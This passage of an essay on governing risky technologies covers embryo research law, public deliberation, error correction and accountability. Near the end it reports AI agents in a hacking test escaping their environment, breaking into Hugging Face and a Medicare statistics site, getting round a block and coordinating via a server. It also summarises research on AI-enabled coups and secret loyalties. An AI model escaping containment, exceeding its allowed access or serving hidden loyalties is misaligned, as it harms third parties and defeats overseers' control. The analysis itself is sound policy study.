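When the government finally introduced its own bill, it let MPs vote according to conscience. On 23 April 1990 they rejected a ban on embryo research by 366 votes to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a page by The Christian Institute, which campaigns on such issues. Days earlier, doctors in London had reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease, a technique the Warnock Committee had thought was a long way off. Their report made the benefits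 of the research harder to dismiss, though it couldn't prove that the research was right.

The dispute the committee had kept out also came back, because MPs used the same bill to vote on the abortion time limit. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1990), the official record, reports that every MP received a plastic model of a foetus in the post that morning. One MP complained that secretaries who had recently suffered miscarriages had to open the boxes.

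The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the 14-day limit law and created the licensing body that the committee had recommended, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The committee had wanted it to be independent of government and research institutions, with scientists well represented but not in charge. Under the Act, neither the chair nor the deputy could be a doctor or embryo researcher, and such people had to make up fewer than half of the other members. Some proposals for regulating AI use licensing bodies as a model.

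Scientists accepted criminal penalties, inspections and a duty to show that a project needed human embryos. In return, they could work legally and without the threat of a sudden ban. Opponents got an outer limit and public control, but the law still allowed researchers to destroy embryos. Someone who thinks an embryo has the same rights as a child would be unlikely to see that as an even compromise. The terms suited gradualists much better, and there were enough of them to win the vote.

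Warnock considered the licensing authority and the 14-day rule the committee's two most important achievements, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*. American history suggests that each depended on the other. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* recounts that a US government ethics board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979. Congress never made it law. Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, which argues against public funding for such work, reports that the board's charter expired but federally funded projects still needed its approval, so the government funded none. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since. Privately funded laboratories could carry on without a national licensing system. Neither side got much of what it wanted, although America's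 deeper conflict over abortion may explain this better than the lack of a good committee.

Opponents had also warned of a slippery slope, and they were partly right. The Act originally allowed research only for purposes such as treating infertility and understanding congenital disease. In December 2000 Parliament approved the government's proposal to add others. But the 14-day limit has held for more than 35 years.

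### When the line starts to bind

In 1984 the 14-day limit on embryo research barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Now researchers destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body. The HFEA, the UK regulator, has recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, 2024). Supporters say that studying embryos in their third and fourth weeks could help explain miscarriages and congenital disorders, and that little other material from this period is available.

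In *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, the regulator's chief executive distinguished two groups of opponents. Some reject all embryo research. Others accept the present settlement but want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for a longer limit.

Another worry is that extending the limit just when it begins to restrict anyone would suggest that it was never a real limit. If the primitive streak justified stopping at 14 days, better laboratory technique doesn't weaken that reason. Gradualists can reply that they were always weighing an embryo's status against the benefits of research, and that the benefits have grown. But they could give the same reply if the limit were 28 days. The 1990 Act also set no date for reviewing the limit, so any request to change it can look like one side going back on the deal.

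Members of the public who have studied the issue seem open to changing the 14-day limit on embryo research. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension* describes a dialogue in which 70 people spent 15 hours with scientists, ethicists and people with personal experience of IVF and embryo donation. Most supported extending or modifying the limit, with conditions. The Nuffield Council has since held a summit of more than 100 citizens, as well as conversations in communities that medical research often overlooks. It planned to publish its findings in autumn 2026.

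The Dutch reached a different compromise. Their Health Council recommended a 28-day limit, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. But on 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, while keeping the limit at 14 days, as Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reported. Until then, Dutch law had allowed research only on spare embryos, which was the position of the four dissenters on the Warnock Committee. Opponents failed to stop scientists from creating embryos, but they kept the time limit and the bans on implanting the embryos and on heritable genetic changes.

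### Scientists at Asilomar, residents in Cambridge

A decade before the Warnock report, biologists had learned to move genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. Some lawyers and journalists also attended.

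The scientists at Asilomar agreed to match precautions to risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and they would postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. Asilomar showed that researchers could restrain themselves, but the organisers had limited the agenda to safety, setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. People who lived near the laboratories had no say.

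When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council asked for a three-month pause on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments and later extended the pause. The city then appointed a small review board of residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA, including a heating-oil dealer, a nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor and a nun.

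The board met for about four months, heard scientists on both sides and staged a debate in which the scientists could question one another. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions such as health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the work. Its members argued that the pursuit of knowledge can't justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it. They didn't claim to know better than the biologists how likely an accident was. In February the council put the recommendations into law and banned the most hazardous class of experiments.

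The pause gave residents time to learn, and Harvard had a strong reason to explain itself because the council could have said no. Many biotechnology companies later came to Cambridge, perhaps partly because its rules were clear, although Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted them anyway. The board had an easier task than the Warnock Committee because safety is a matter of degree and few residents objected to the research itself, apart from its risks.

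### Danish panels and a British debate

From 1987, the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, regularly organised consensus conferences, each with a panel of about 10 to 16 lay citizens. The panel spent two weekends learning about a technology and writing its own questions. It then questioned experts in public for a couple of days and wrote a report that all its members could accept, noting any remaining disagreement.

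After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and farming, Parliament excluded genetic work on animals from a national research programme. After a conference on food irradiation in 1989, it decided to allow the process only for dried spices. Both decisions split the issue and allowed the part that worried people least. However, the panels only advised, and other conferences had less visible effects. The board depended on politicians, who ended its state funding in 2011, but it survived as an independent foundation.

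In 2003, Britain tried to involve far more people through "GM Nation?", a government-sponsored national debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Over about six weeks, organisers and local groups held more than 600 meetings, and the public returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

Anyone could take part in the debate, so the people who cared most filled the meetings, and most of them opposed GM crops. In a separate survey by the debate's independent evaluators, roughly a third of the public opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and many were undecided. The organisers had expected the open meetings to attract people with strong views, so they also recruited 77 people with no strong involvement for closed discussion groups. These participants became more worried about the risks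 as they learned more, but they also saw more possible benefits, especially in medicine and for poor countries. The wider public therefore shared the concern expressed at the open meetings, but less strongly.

Ministers could easily discount the result. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and said it would judge each crop separately. It refused two crops after field trials showed harm to wildlife, and conditionally approved a GM maize, which its maker soon withdrew. The debate had measured opposition but had not required opponents and supporters to work out terms. People who choose to attend also can't make concessions on behalf of those who stay at home. Organisers of mini-publics on AI usually choose participants by lottery to avoid this problem.

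### How Polis finds agreement

Taiwan's vTaiwan process let people choose whether to take part but counted their views differently. Volunteer programmers started it after student protesters occupied parliament in 2014 over a trade deal with China. Its main tool, Polis, is open-source software from the United States. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to one another, which leaves little room for personal attacks.

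Polis records each vote as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. With 100 statements, each person's votes form a list of 100 numbers, and people who vote alike have similar lists. Polis uses a standard statistical method to find the two directions in which people differ most, and plots everyone on a map with those directions as its axes. To find clusters, it places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the number that separates the groups most clearly.

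To find common ground, Polis multiplies the share of agreement in each cluster. In this invented example, 80 people belong to one cluster and 20 to the other:

| | Agreement in cluster A (80 people) | Agreement in cluster B (20 people) | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Statement 2 | 70% | 65% | 69% | 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.46 |

The first statement would win an ordinary vote, but the second gets a much higher score because both clusters support it. (The real formula also pulls each share slightly towards a half, so that a handful of votes doesn't count for too much.) Recruiting thousands of like-minded people makes one cluster bigger but doesn't raise the score of a statement the other cluster rejects. People who write statements therefore have a reason to look for wording their opponents could support.

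In 2015 vTaiwan used Polis to discuss Uber, the ride-hailing company, whose unlicensed drivers were competing with taxis. People divided into supporters and critics, but both groups backed statements about fair rules, proper insurance and better service from taxis. Officials then discussed these points with Uber, taxi associations and academics in a meeting that anyone could watch online. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi. These taxis could take bookings by app and didn't have to be yellow, but their drivers needed professional licences.

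The government still had to enforce the compromise with Uber. The company suspended its service in 2017 after the government sharply raised fines, returned by working with car-rental firms, and moved towards the taxi system after the rules changed again in 2019. vTaiwan also contributed to a 2017 law that lets companies test new financial services under relaxed rules, but officials were never obliged to follow its results, and they used it less in later years.

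Like the Habermas Machine, Polis may favour vague statements because most people can agree with them. Almost everybody wants better taxis, for example, but officials had to make the hard choices about who would need a licence and how much it would cost.

### Where compromise fails

Polis can't detect what people who never log on have in common with others, since they form no cluster. The Warnock Committee similarly regretted hearing from fewer minority and special interest groups than it wanted. Participants may find it easiest to agree on terms that burden someone who isn't taking part. Opponents of embryo research would say this happened in 1990, because the embryo lost most and could never have taken part.

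A compromise can also be incoherent. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a parliament that settles the abortion dispute by banning abortion only for women born in even years. Each side would get about half of what it wanted, but nearly everyone would find the law absurd, because it treats people differently for no reason that either side accepts. The 14-day rule is more coherent, since an embryo's stage of development matters to many people on both sides. Even so, the Warnock Committee noticed that its controls on very early embryos would be stricter than those on research using older, aborted foetuses. It called this "totally illogical" and urged the government to consider closing the gap.

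Compromise is harder over advanced AI, because some people think that building it at all could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that making superhuman AI with anything like current methods would do so. An opponent of embryo research can see a tighter limit as saving some embryos, but the benefit of allowing fewer AI projects depends on how dangerous each one is. If each project independently carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, cutting ten projects to one would reduce the total risk from about 10% to 1%. If each carried a 95% chance, the same cut would reduce the risk only from nearly 100% to 95%.

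People who disagree about how dangerous a technology is could still agree to let development continue, and decide in advance which test results would stop it. Both optimists and pessimists might sign, because each side would expect the results to support its view. They would have to sign early, while the limit would barely restrict developers, just as scientists accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research before they could grow embryos for that long. But such a deal protects people only if the tests reveal the danger while there is still time to stop. Pessimists who doubt the tests can do this would have little reason to accept the deal.

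## Finding and correcting mistakes

Some decisions about technology will be wrong however carefully people make them, so every way of governing it depends on noticing danger in time. Three twentieth-century writers concluded that institutions should focus less on avoiding every mistake and more on finding and reversing mistakes quickly.

### Popper, Lindblom and Collingridge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the long-run course of a society, since it depends partly on discoveries that people have yet to make. He therefore preferred reforms small enough that reformers could compare the results with their expectations. A planner who remakes everything at once can't tell which change caused a failure. The planner also has to silence complaints to keep the plan going, which removes the evidence that it is failing. In *The Open Society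 and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and he didn't assume that voters would choose wise ones.

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, reached a similar view by looking at how officials work. In his essay "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that officials can't list every option and consequence, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and expect to try again. He added in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) that nobody needs to see the whole problem if many groups each protect their own interests and adjust to one another, since a side effect that one agency overlooks is often another's main concern.

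Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli policy scholar, objected in 1964 that small steps work only if present policies are tolerable and the problems change slowly. With a new technology, both conditions can fail. Lindblom's argument also depends on every interest having a group to watch over it, and people whom a technology has not yet harmed rarely have one.

David Collingridge applied this way of thinking to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His dilemma is that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing the technology has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that new technologies are still changing, and that their effects appear only once people have deployed them widely and built other things around them.

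One of Collingridge's examples was leaded petrol. Oil companies added lead from 1923 because it stopped engines knocking. Carmakers then designed more powerful engines that needed it, and refineries planned their equipment around it. When evidence of harm accumulated, removing the lead meant changing the engines and refineries too.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake should be quick and inexpensive to detect, do little damage in the meantime and be inexpensive to undo. Society should also keep alternatives available, so that abandoning one technology doesn't leave it with nothing. This advice doesn't settle who should decide, because a dictator could choose small, adaptable power stations and a parliament could commit itself to a 40-year reactor programme. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling reassess his work in light of later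 concerns about accountability and public engagement. Whether his advice favours democracy depends on how much easier open challenge makes it to find mistakes, compared with how much harder it makes it to reach decisions.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose a technology does harm at a steady rate until somebody stops it. Then:

harm = monthly rate × (months to detect + months to decide)

Suppose a technology causes 10 units of harm a month. Under centralised control, subordinates hide bad news and outsiders can't investigate, so the authority takes 18 months to detect the harm, but only one more to act. The total harm is 10 × (18 + 1), or 190 units. In a contested system, journalists and rivals find the harm in 4 months, but hearings and lawsuits take another 10. The total harm is 10 × (4 + 10), or 140 units.

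Contestation does better only if it saves more time in detecting harm than it adds in making decisions. In this invented example, it saves 14 months and adds 9. If better instruments and more honest staff let the central authority detect the harm after 12 months, its total would fall to 130 and it would do better than contestation.

If the harm becomes permanent at month 12, neither arrangement prevents it. The central authority hasn't noticed the harm by then, and people in the contested system have known about it for eight months but are still arguing. A contested system could avoid this by giving someone the power to order a temporary pause while the argument continues, as when the Cambridge city council paused recombinant DNA research.

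| Arrangement | Months to detect | Months to act | Total harm | Acts before month 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | 18 | 1 | 190 | No |
| Contested system | 4 | 10 | 140 | No |
| Contested system with a quick pause | 4 | 1 | 50 | Yes |

Harm often grows as more people adopt a technology, so later months of delay are worse than early ones. If harm starts at 1 unit in the first month and rises by 1 unit each month, the total reaches 190 units after 19 months of delay and 105 after 14. The gap between the two systems grows from 50 units to 85.

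The model leaves out false alarms. A system that encourages people to raise objections will receive more mistaken ones, and if a harmless technology brings benefits worth 10 a month, pausing it for ten months loses 100. The model also treats detection as a single event. In a real organisation, an engineer may know about a fault for years before anyone with the power to fix it pays attention.

### What happens to bad news in autocracies

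In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He pointed to India, where the Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, but no famine on that scale occurred after independence in 1947, despite serious crop failures. In China, close to 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961. Local officials had inflated their harvest figures, and at the worst point the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. China had no free press to correct the figures and no opposition party to hold the government accountable for its mistake.

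Critics point to the food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when both countries had elected governments. Sen himself identified a bigger limitation in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), where he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. A free press is good at exposing a sudden disaster, but it may pay little attention to deaths that happen at the same rate every year, and some harms from technology will be similarly steady.

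In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the University of Chicago economist Luis Martínez compared the economic growth that governments reported with independent satellite records of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. His data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35%, so a reported 5% could really be about 3.7%. An autocrat may privately have better figures than the published ones, so the study is more direct evidence of what outsiders learn than of what the ruler knows.

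In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes. The timing of such a death has little to do with the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is a likely cause. They found that growth changed markedly after the deaths of autocrats, rising in some cases and falling in others, but they found no clear effect after the deaths of democratic leaders. A ruler with few constraints can therefore do a lot of good or a lot of damage, and a country with a bad one may have to wait until that ruler dies to correct the mistake.

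All three studies support the idea that concentrated power distorts information or makes errors larger, but none of them concerns technology. Journalists can recognize hunger, but recognizing the first signs that an AI system is dangerous may require specialist training and access to the system. A company also differs from a dictatorship because its employees can leave and courts can overrule it. Above all, researchers can compare outcomes across many harvests and many leaders, but they have few cases to compare for a technology that could cause permanent harm.

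### Reactor faults in two countries

Soviet engineers discovered a dangerous fault in the Chernobyl type of reactor during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, more than two years before the accident. Operators slow a reactor by lowering control rods into its core. In this design, each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Because graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there briefly sped up. The designers informed other plants and planned changes, but had not made them by 1986, and Chernobyl's operators didn't understand how serious the fault was. The authorities had also kept quiet about a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad that could have served as a warning.

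On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant ran a safety test that left the reactor unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the descending rods contributed to the power surge that destroyed the reactor. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the fallout, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. It then mainly blamed the operators, who had broken several rules. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency largely accepted this explanation in 1986. In a revised report in 1992, they gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to share what engineers already knew.

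In the model's terms, the Soviet system had detected the fault but failed to use that advantage. Because of secrecy, people living near the reactors, who had the strongest reason to demand a repair, did not know one was needed. After the explosion made the danger undeniable, the same government modified its remaining reactors of this type.

The United States was a democracy, but for 20 years it left both the promotion and the regulation of civilian nuclear power to one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The congressional committee that supervised the AEC also wanted the industry to grow. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When its scientists updated the work in the mid-1960s for larger reactors, they estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The AEC withheld the new study until 1973, when critics threatened to sue for it.

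By then another dispute, over emergency cooling, had become public. If a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped before it could flood the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of outside critics, pressed the issue, and the AEC opened hearings in January 1972. Under questioning, some of the AEC's own specialists admitted they doubted the safety rules. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion of nuclear power to another agency.

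Authorities in both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted nuclear power to succeed and withheld bad news about it. American critics could expose that news and press for change by demanding documents, questioning witnesses and lobbying Congress. They forced a reform without a catastrophe to prompt it, though it took them two decades. The better American safety record also owes a lot to engineering, since American commercial reactors didn't have the Soviet control-rod fault and most had strong containment buildings.

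### When challenges protect a mistake

Contestation worked less well in the case of leaded petrol. In 1924 several American workers died while making the additive. At a public conference the following year, doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the population. A government committee found no good reason to ban the product but called for more research. For the next four decades, industry-funded scientists did most of that research and maintained that ordinary exposure was harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural.

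The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973. Manufacturers sued, and a panel of judges struck down the rule. The full appeals court restored it in 1976 by a single vote, but the United States didn't completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. The doctors had been free to object from the start, but the companies had more money for research and lawyers. They could also use the courts, which are supposed to protect people from the powerful, to keep selling a harmful product.

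People can also block something useful by using their right to challenge a decision. In 2000 scientists announced Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of this vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, after food regulators in several countries had judged it safe. Greenpeace and a Philippine farmers' group went to court, and in 2024 judges revoked the permit because they thought the evidence of safety was incomplete.

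Opponents of the rice caused only part of the delay. The first version contained too little beta-carotene, and breeders needed years to develop varieties that farmers would want. Vitamin supplements also help many of the same children. Still, the case suggests that critics detect some mistakes more easily than others. If a crop makes people ill, the victims and their lawyers have someone to blame, but a child who goes blind for lack of a crop that nobody planted probably never hears of the crop. Where decisions are open to challenge, people may quickly find the harm a technology causes but largely miss the harm from not using it.

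### Two break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of some AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking for material that would help them complete the test.

One warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and noticed that agents were using a software server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet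 the next day.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

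OpenAI noticed the problem on 19 July, and only because agents attacking OpenAI's own systems had set off an alert. When it contacted Hugging Face the next day about stolen credentials, the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests that day and cut the test environment's access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and of models derived from it.

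The last part of this sequence fits the model well, since an outsider found the problem first and a central authority acted within hours of understanding it. The events of June fit the model less well, because OpenAI's staff had detected the behaviour but made the wrong decision about it, much as Soviet engineers had with the control rods. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An outside inspector with access to the June alert might have insisted on a halt, but could also have misread it.

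OpenAI commissioned an independent review from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the May sighting and the June decision. The public knows about them because OpenAI chose to include them in its own report, where it accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

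Hugging Face was also less independent than it looked, because it needed other developers' AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that others can download and run on their own machines. If a single controller had owned every capable model, Hugging Face would have needed that controller's help to investigate an attack by the controller's own agents.

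The publicity after July led OpenAI to search its records for other incidents, and it found a break-in at a website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an agent researching medical spending had got round a block on the site. It obtained some non-public statistics and file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order the documents that the government released to parliament, which show that OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, by e-mailing an address for tip-offs from the public.

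| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics site |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 18 June |
| Who first noticed | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from break-in to OpenAI's notice | 9 | 84 |

About 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident, and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said a warning with partial information would have been better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An early warning might have contained errors,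 but it would have let the site's operator fix the flaw a month sooner.

The Australian authorities did no better at detection. Kwon agreed at the hearing that they might never have found the break-in without the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took the site offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident on the 19th. Meanwhile, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". An elected government can want to control bad news as much as a company does, but a senator could ask for the government's e-mails, and in November it had to make them public.

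On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. The recommendations ask officials to consider deadlines for reporting AI-related cyber incidents but set no rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The United States Congress was still debating mandatory reporting in December, at a pace that Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described as "incremental".

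Reporting rules matter most for mistakes that have no outside victim. Hugging Face could find the agents because they were on its servers, just as workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant could detect the Chernobyl accident because the fallout reached them. But OpenAI's agents had spent weeks in May and June exchanging messages and breaking into a server inside the company. Even with a free press and an active opposition, outsiders can't correct such a mistake unless the company has to tell them about it or let them look.

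## Holding decision-makers to account when power is concentrated

Australia would have learned of the Medicare break-in sooner under a reporting rule, but information is only the first part of accountability. In "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens also includes judgement by an outside body, such as a parliament or a court, and the possibility of a sanction, such as a fine, dismissal or defeat at an election.

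Some arrangements provide information without sanctions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, reviewed a proposed framework that would require a government testing centre to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Officials might learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to stop its release. The institute also warned that nobody can enforce reporting rules until their terms are clear. Four years after a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident.

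### When abuse doesn't pay

The economist Gary Becker argued in "Crime and Punishment" (1968) that offenders weigh what they could gain against the punishment they expect. By the same reasoning, the threat of a sanction deters someone from abusing power when:

gain < chance of detection × chance of sanction after detection × loss from the sanction

Suppose the head of a company could gain 10 by abusing power and would lose 40 if punished. The threat of punishment deters abuse if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the chance of being punished once caught, exceeds a quarter.

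| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of sanction | Expected loss | Deters a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with strong rivals | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25.6 | Yes |
| Secret, with strong rivals | 0.5 | 0.8 | 16 | Yes |
| Open, with weak rivals | 0.8 | 0.4 | 12.8 | Yes |
| Secret, with weak rivals | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | No |

Secrecy makes misconduct harder to detect, and a lack of rivals makes it less likely to be punished because someone has to act on the discovery. An opposition party can campaign on a scandal, an independent prosecutor can bring charges, and customers can move to a competitor. In this invented example, deterrence survives either weakness alone but fails when both occur together, which tends to happen when one authority controls both the records and the people who might punish it.

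A heavier penalty could make up for a low chance of punishment. In the last row, any loss above 50 would restore deterrence. But this doesn't work against someone trying to take over a country, because the gain is enormous and success removes everyone who could impose the penalty. Such a person has to worry mainly about failing. The condition is also of little use for honest mistakes, or for leaders so sure they are right that they don't expect punishment.

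### Soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse

Attempts to seize power have often failed because too few people obeyed. David Hume observed in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that the governed are always stronger than their rulers, who therefore depend on people's opinion of them. The need for obedience limited rulers before constitutions existed, and it still does where courts and elections don't work.

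In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of right-wing officers occupied Berlin. Senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank withheld money, and workers went on strike across Germany. Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government. Elite KGB troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed soon afterwards.

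Refusing an order doesn't always prevent it from being carried out. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese leadership replaced him, and other commanders obeyed. A ruler can survive a few refusals if enough other people cooperate.

Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 separate units, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 12%. If machines replaced most of the units and the plot needed only three, the chance would be about 73%. Real decisions aren't independent, because soldiers watch one another and one refusal can encourage others. Plotters also try to convince everyone that they have already won, but a plotter who needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

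### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove much of this need for other people. They focus on future systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning strategy, developing weapons and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk.

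Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a short summary of the report, lists three risk factors. The first is that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, whereas human soldiers and officials also have consciences, families and a duty to the law. The second is that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a government might rely on a system that served somebody else. The third is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would leave everyone else less able to resist.

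Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three ways to seize power using AI. Plotters could subvert an existing army that relied on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last might be the hardest to stop, since each step could look like an ordinary use of the leader's powers.

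Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If an army bought all its AI from one company, a single secret loyalty could affect the whole force. With several suppliers, plotters would have to compromise each one.

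These proposals depend partly on the people they are meant to restrain. A company's rules against misuse offer limited protection if its chief executive misuses the systems and can dismiss whoever enforces the rules. The analysis is also a forecast, since no AI-enabled coup has happened and researchers cannot compare cases as they can for ordinary coups. But the central argument rests on only two assumptions, that AI will be able to do much of the work of soldiers and officials, and that it will obey whoever controls it.

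### The narrow corridor

A state can also become too weak to protect people. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that liberty needs a capable state and a society strong enough to restrain it. They call an over-powerful state that suppresses its citizens the despotic Leviathan. Under an absent Leviathan, nobody keeps order or defends people's rights. Free societies live in the corridor between the two, and have to keep adjusting to stay there because the state and society both try to expand their power.

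In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work, could push a society out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use it to analyse huge streams of data and watch citizens far more closely. It could also automate decisions that officials now make case by case, removing the chance for an official to hesitate over an order they think is unjust. In the other direction, companies and private groups with powerful AI might coordinate faster than public agencies and escape their control.

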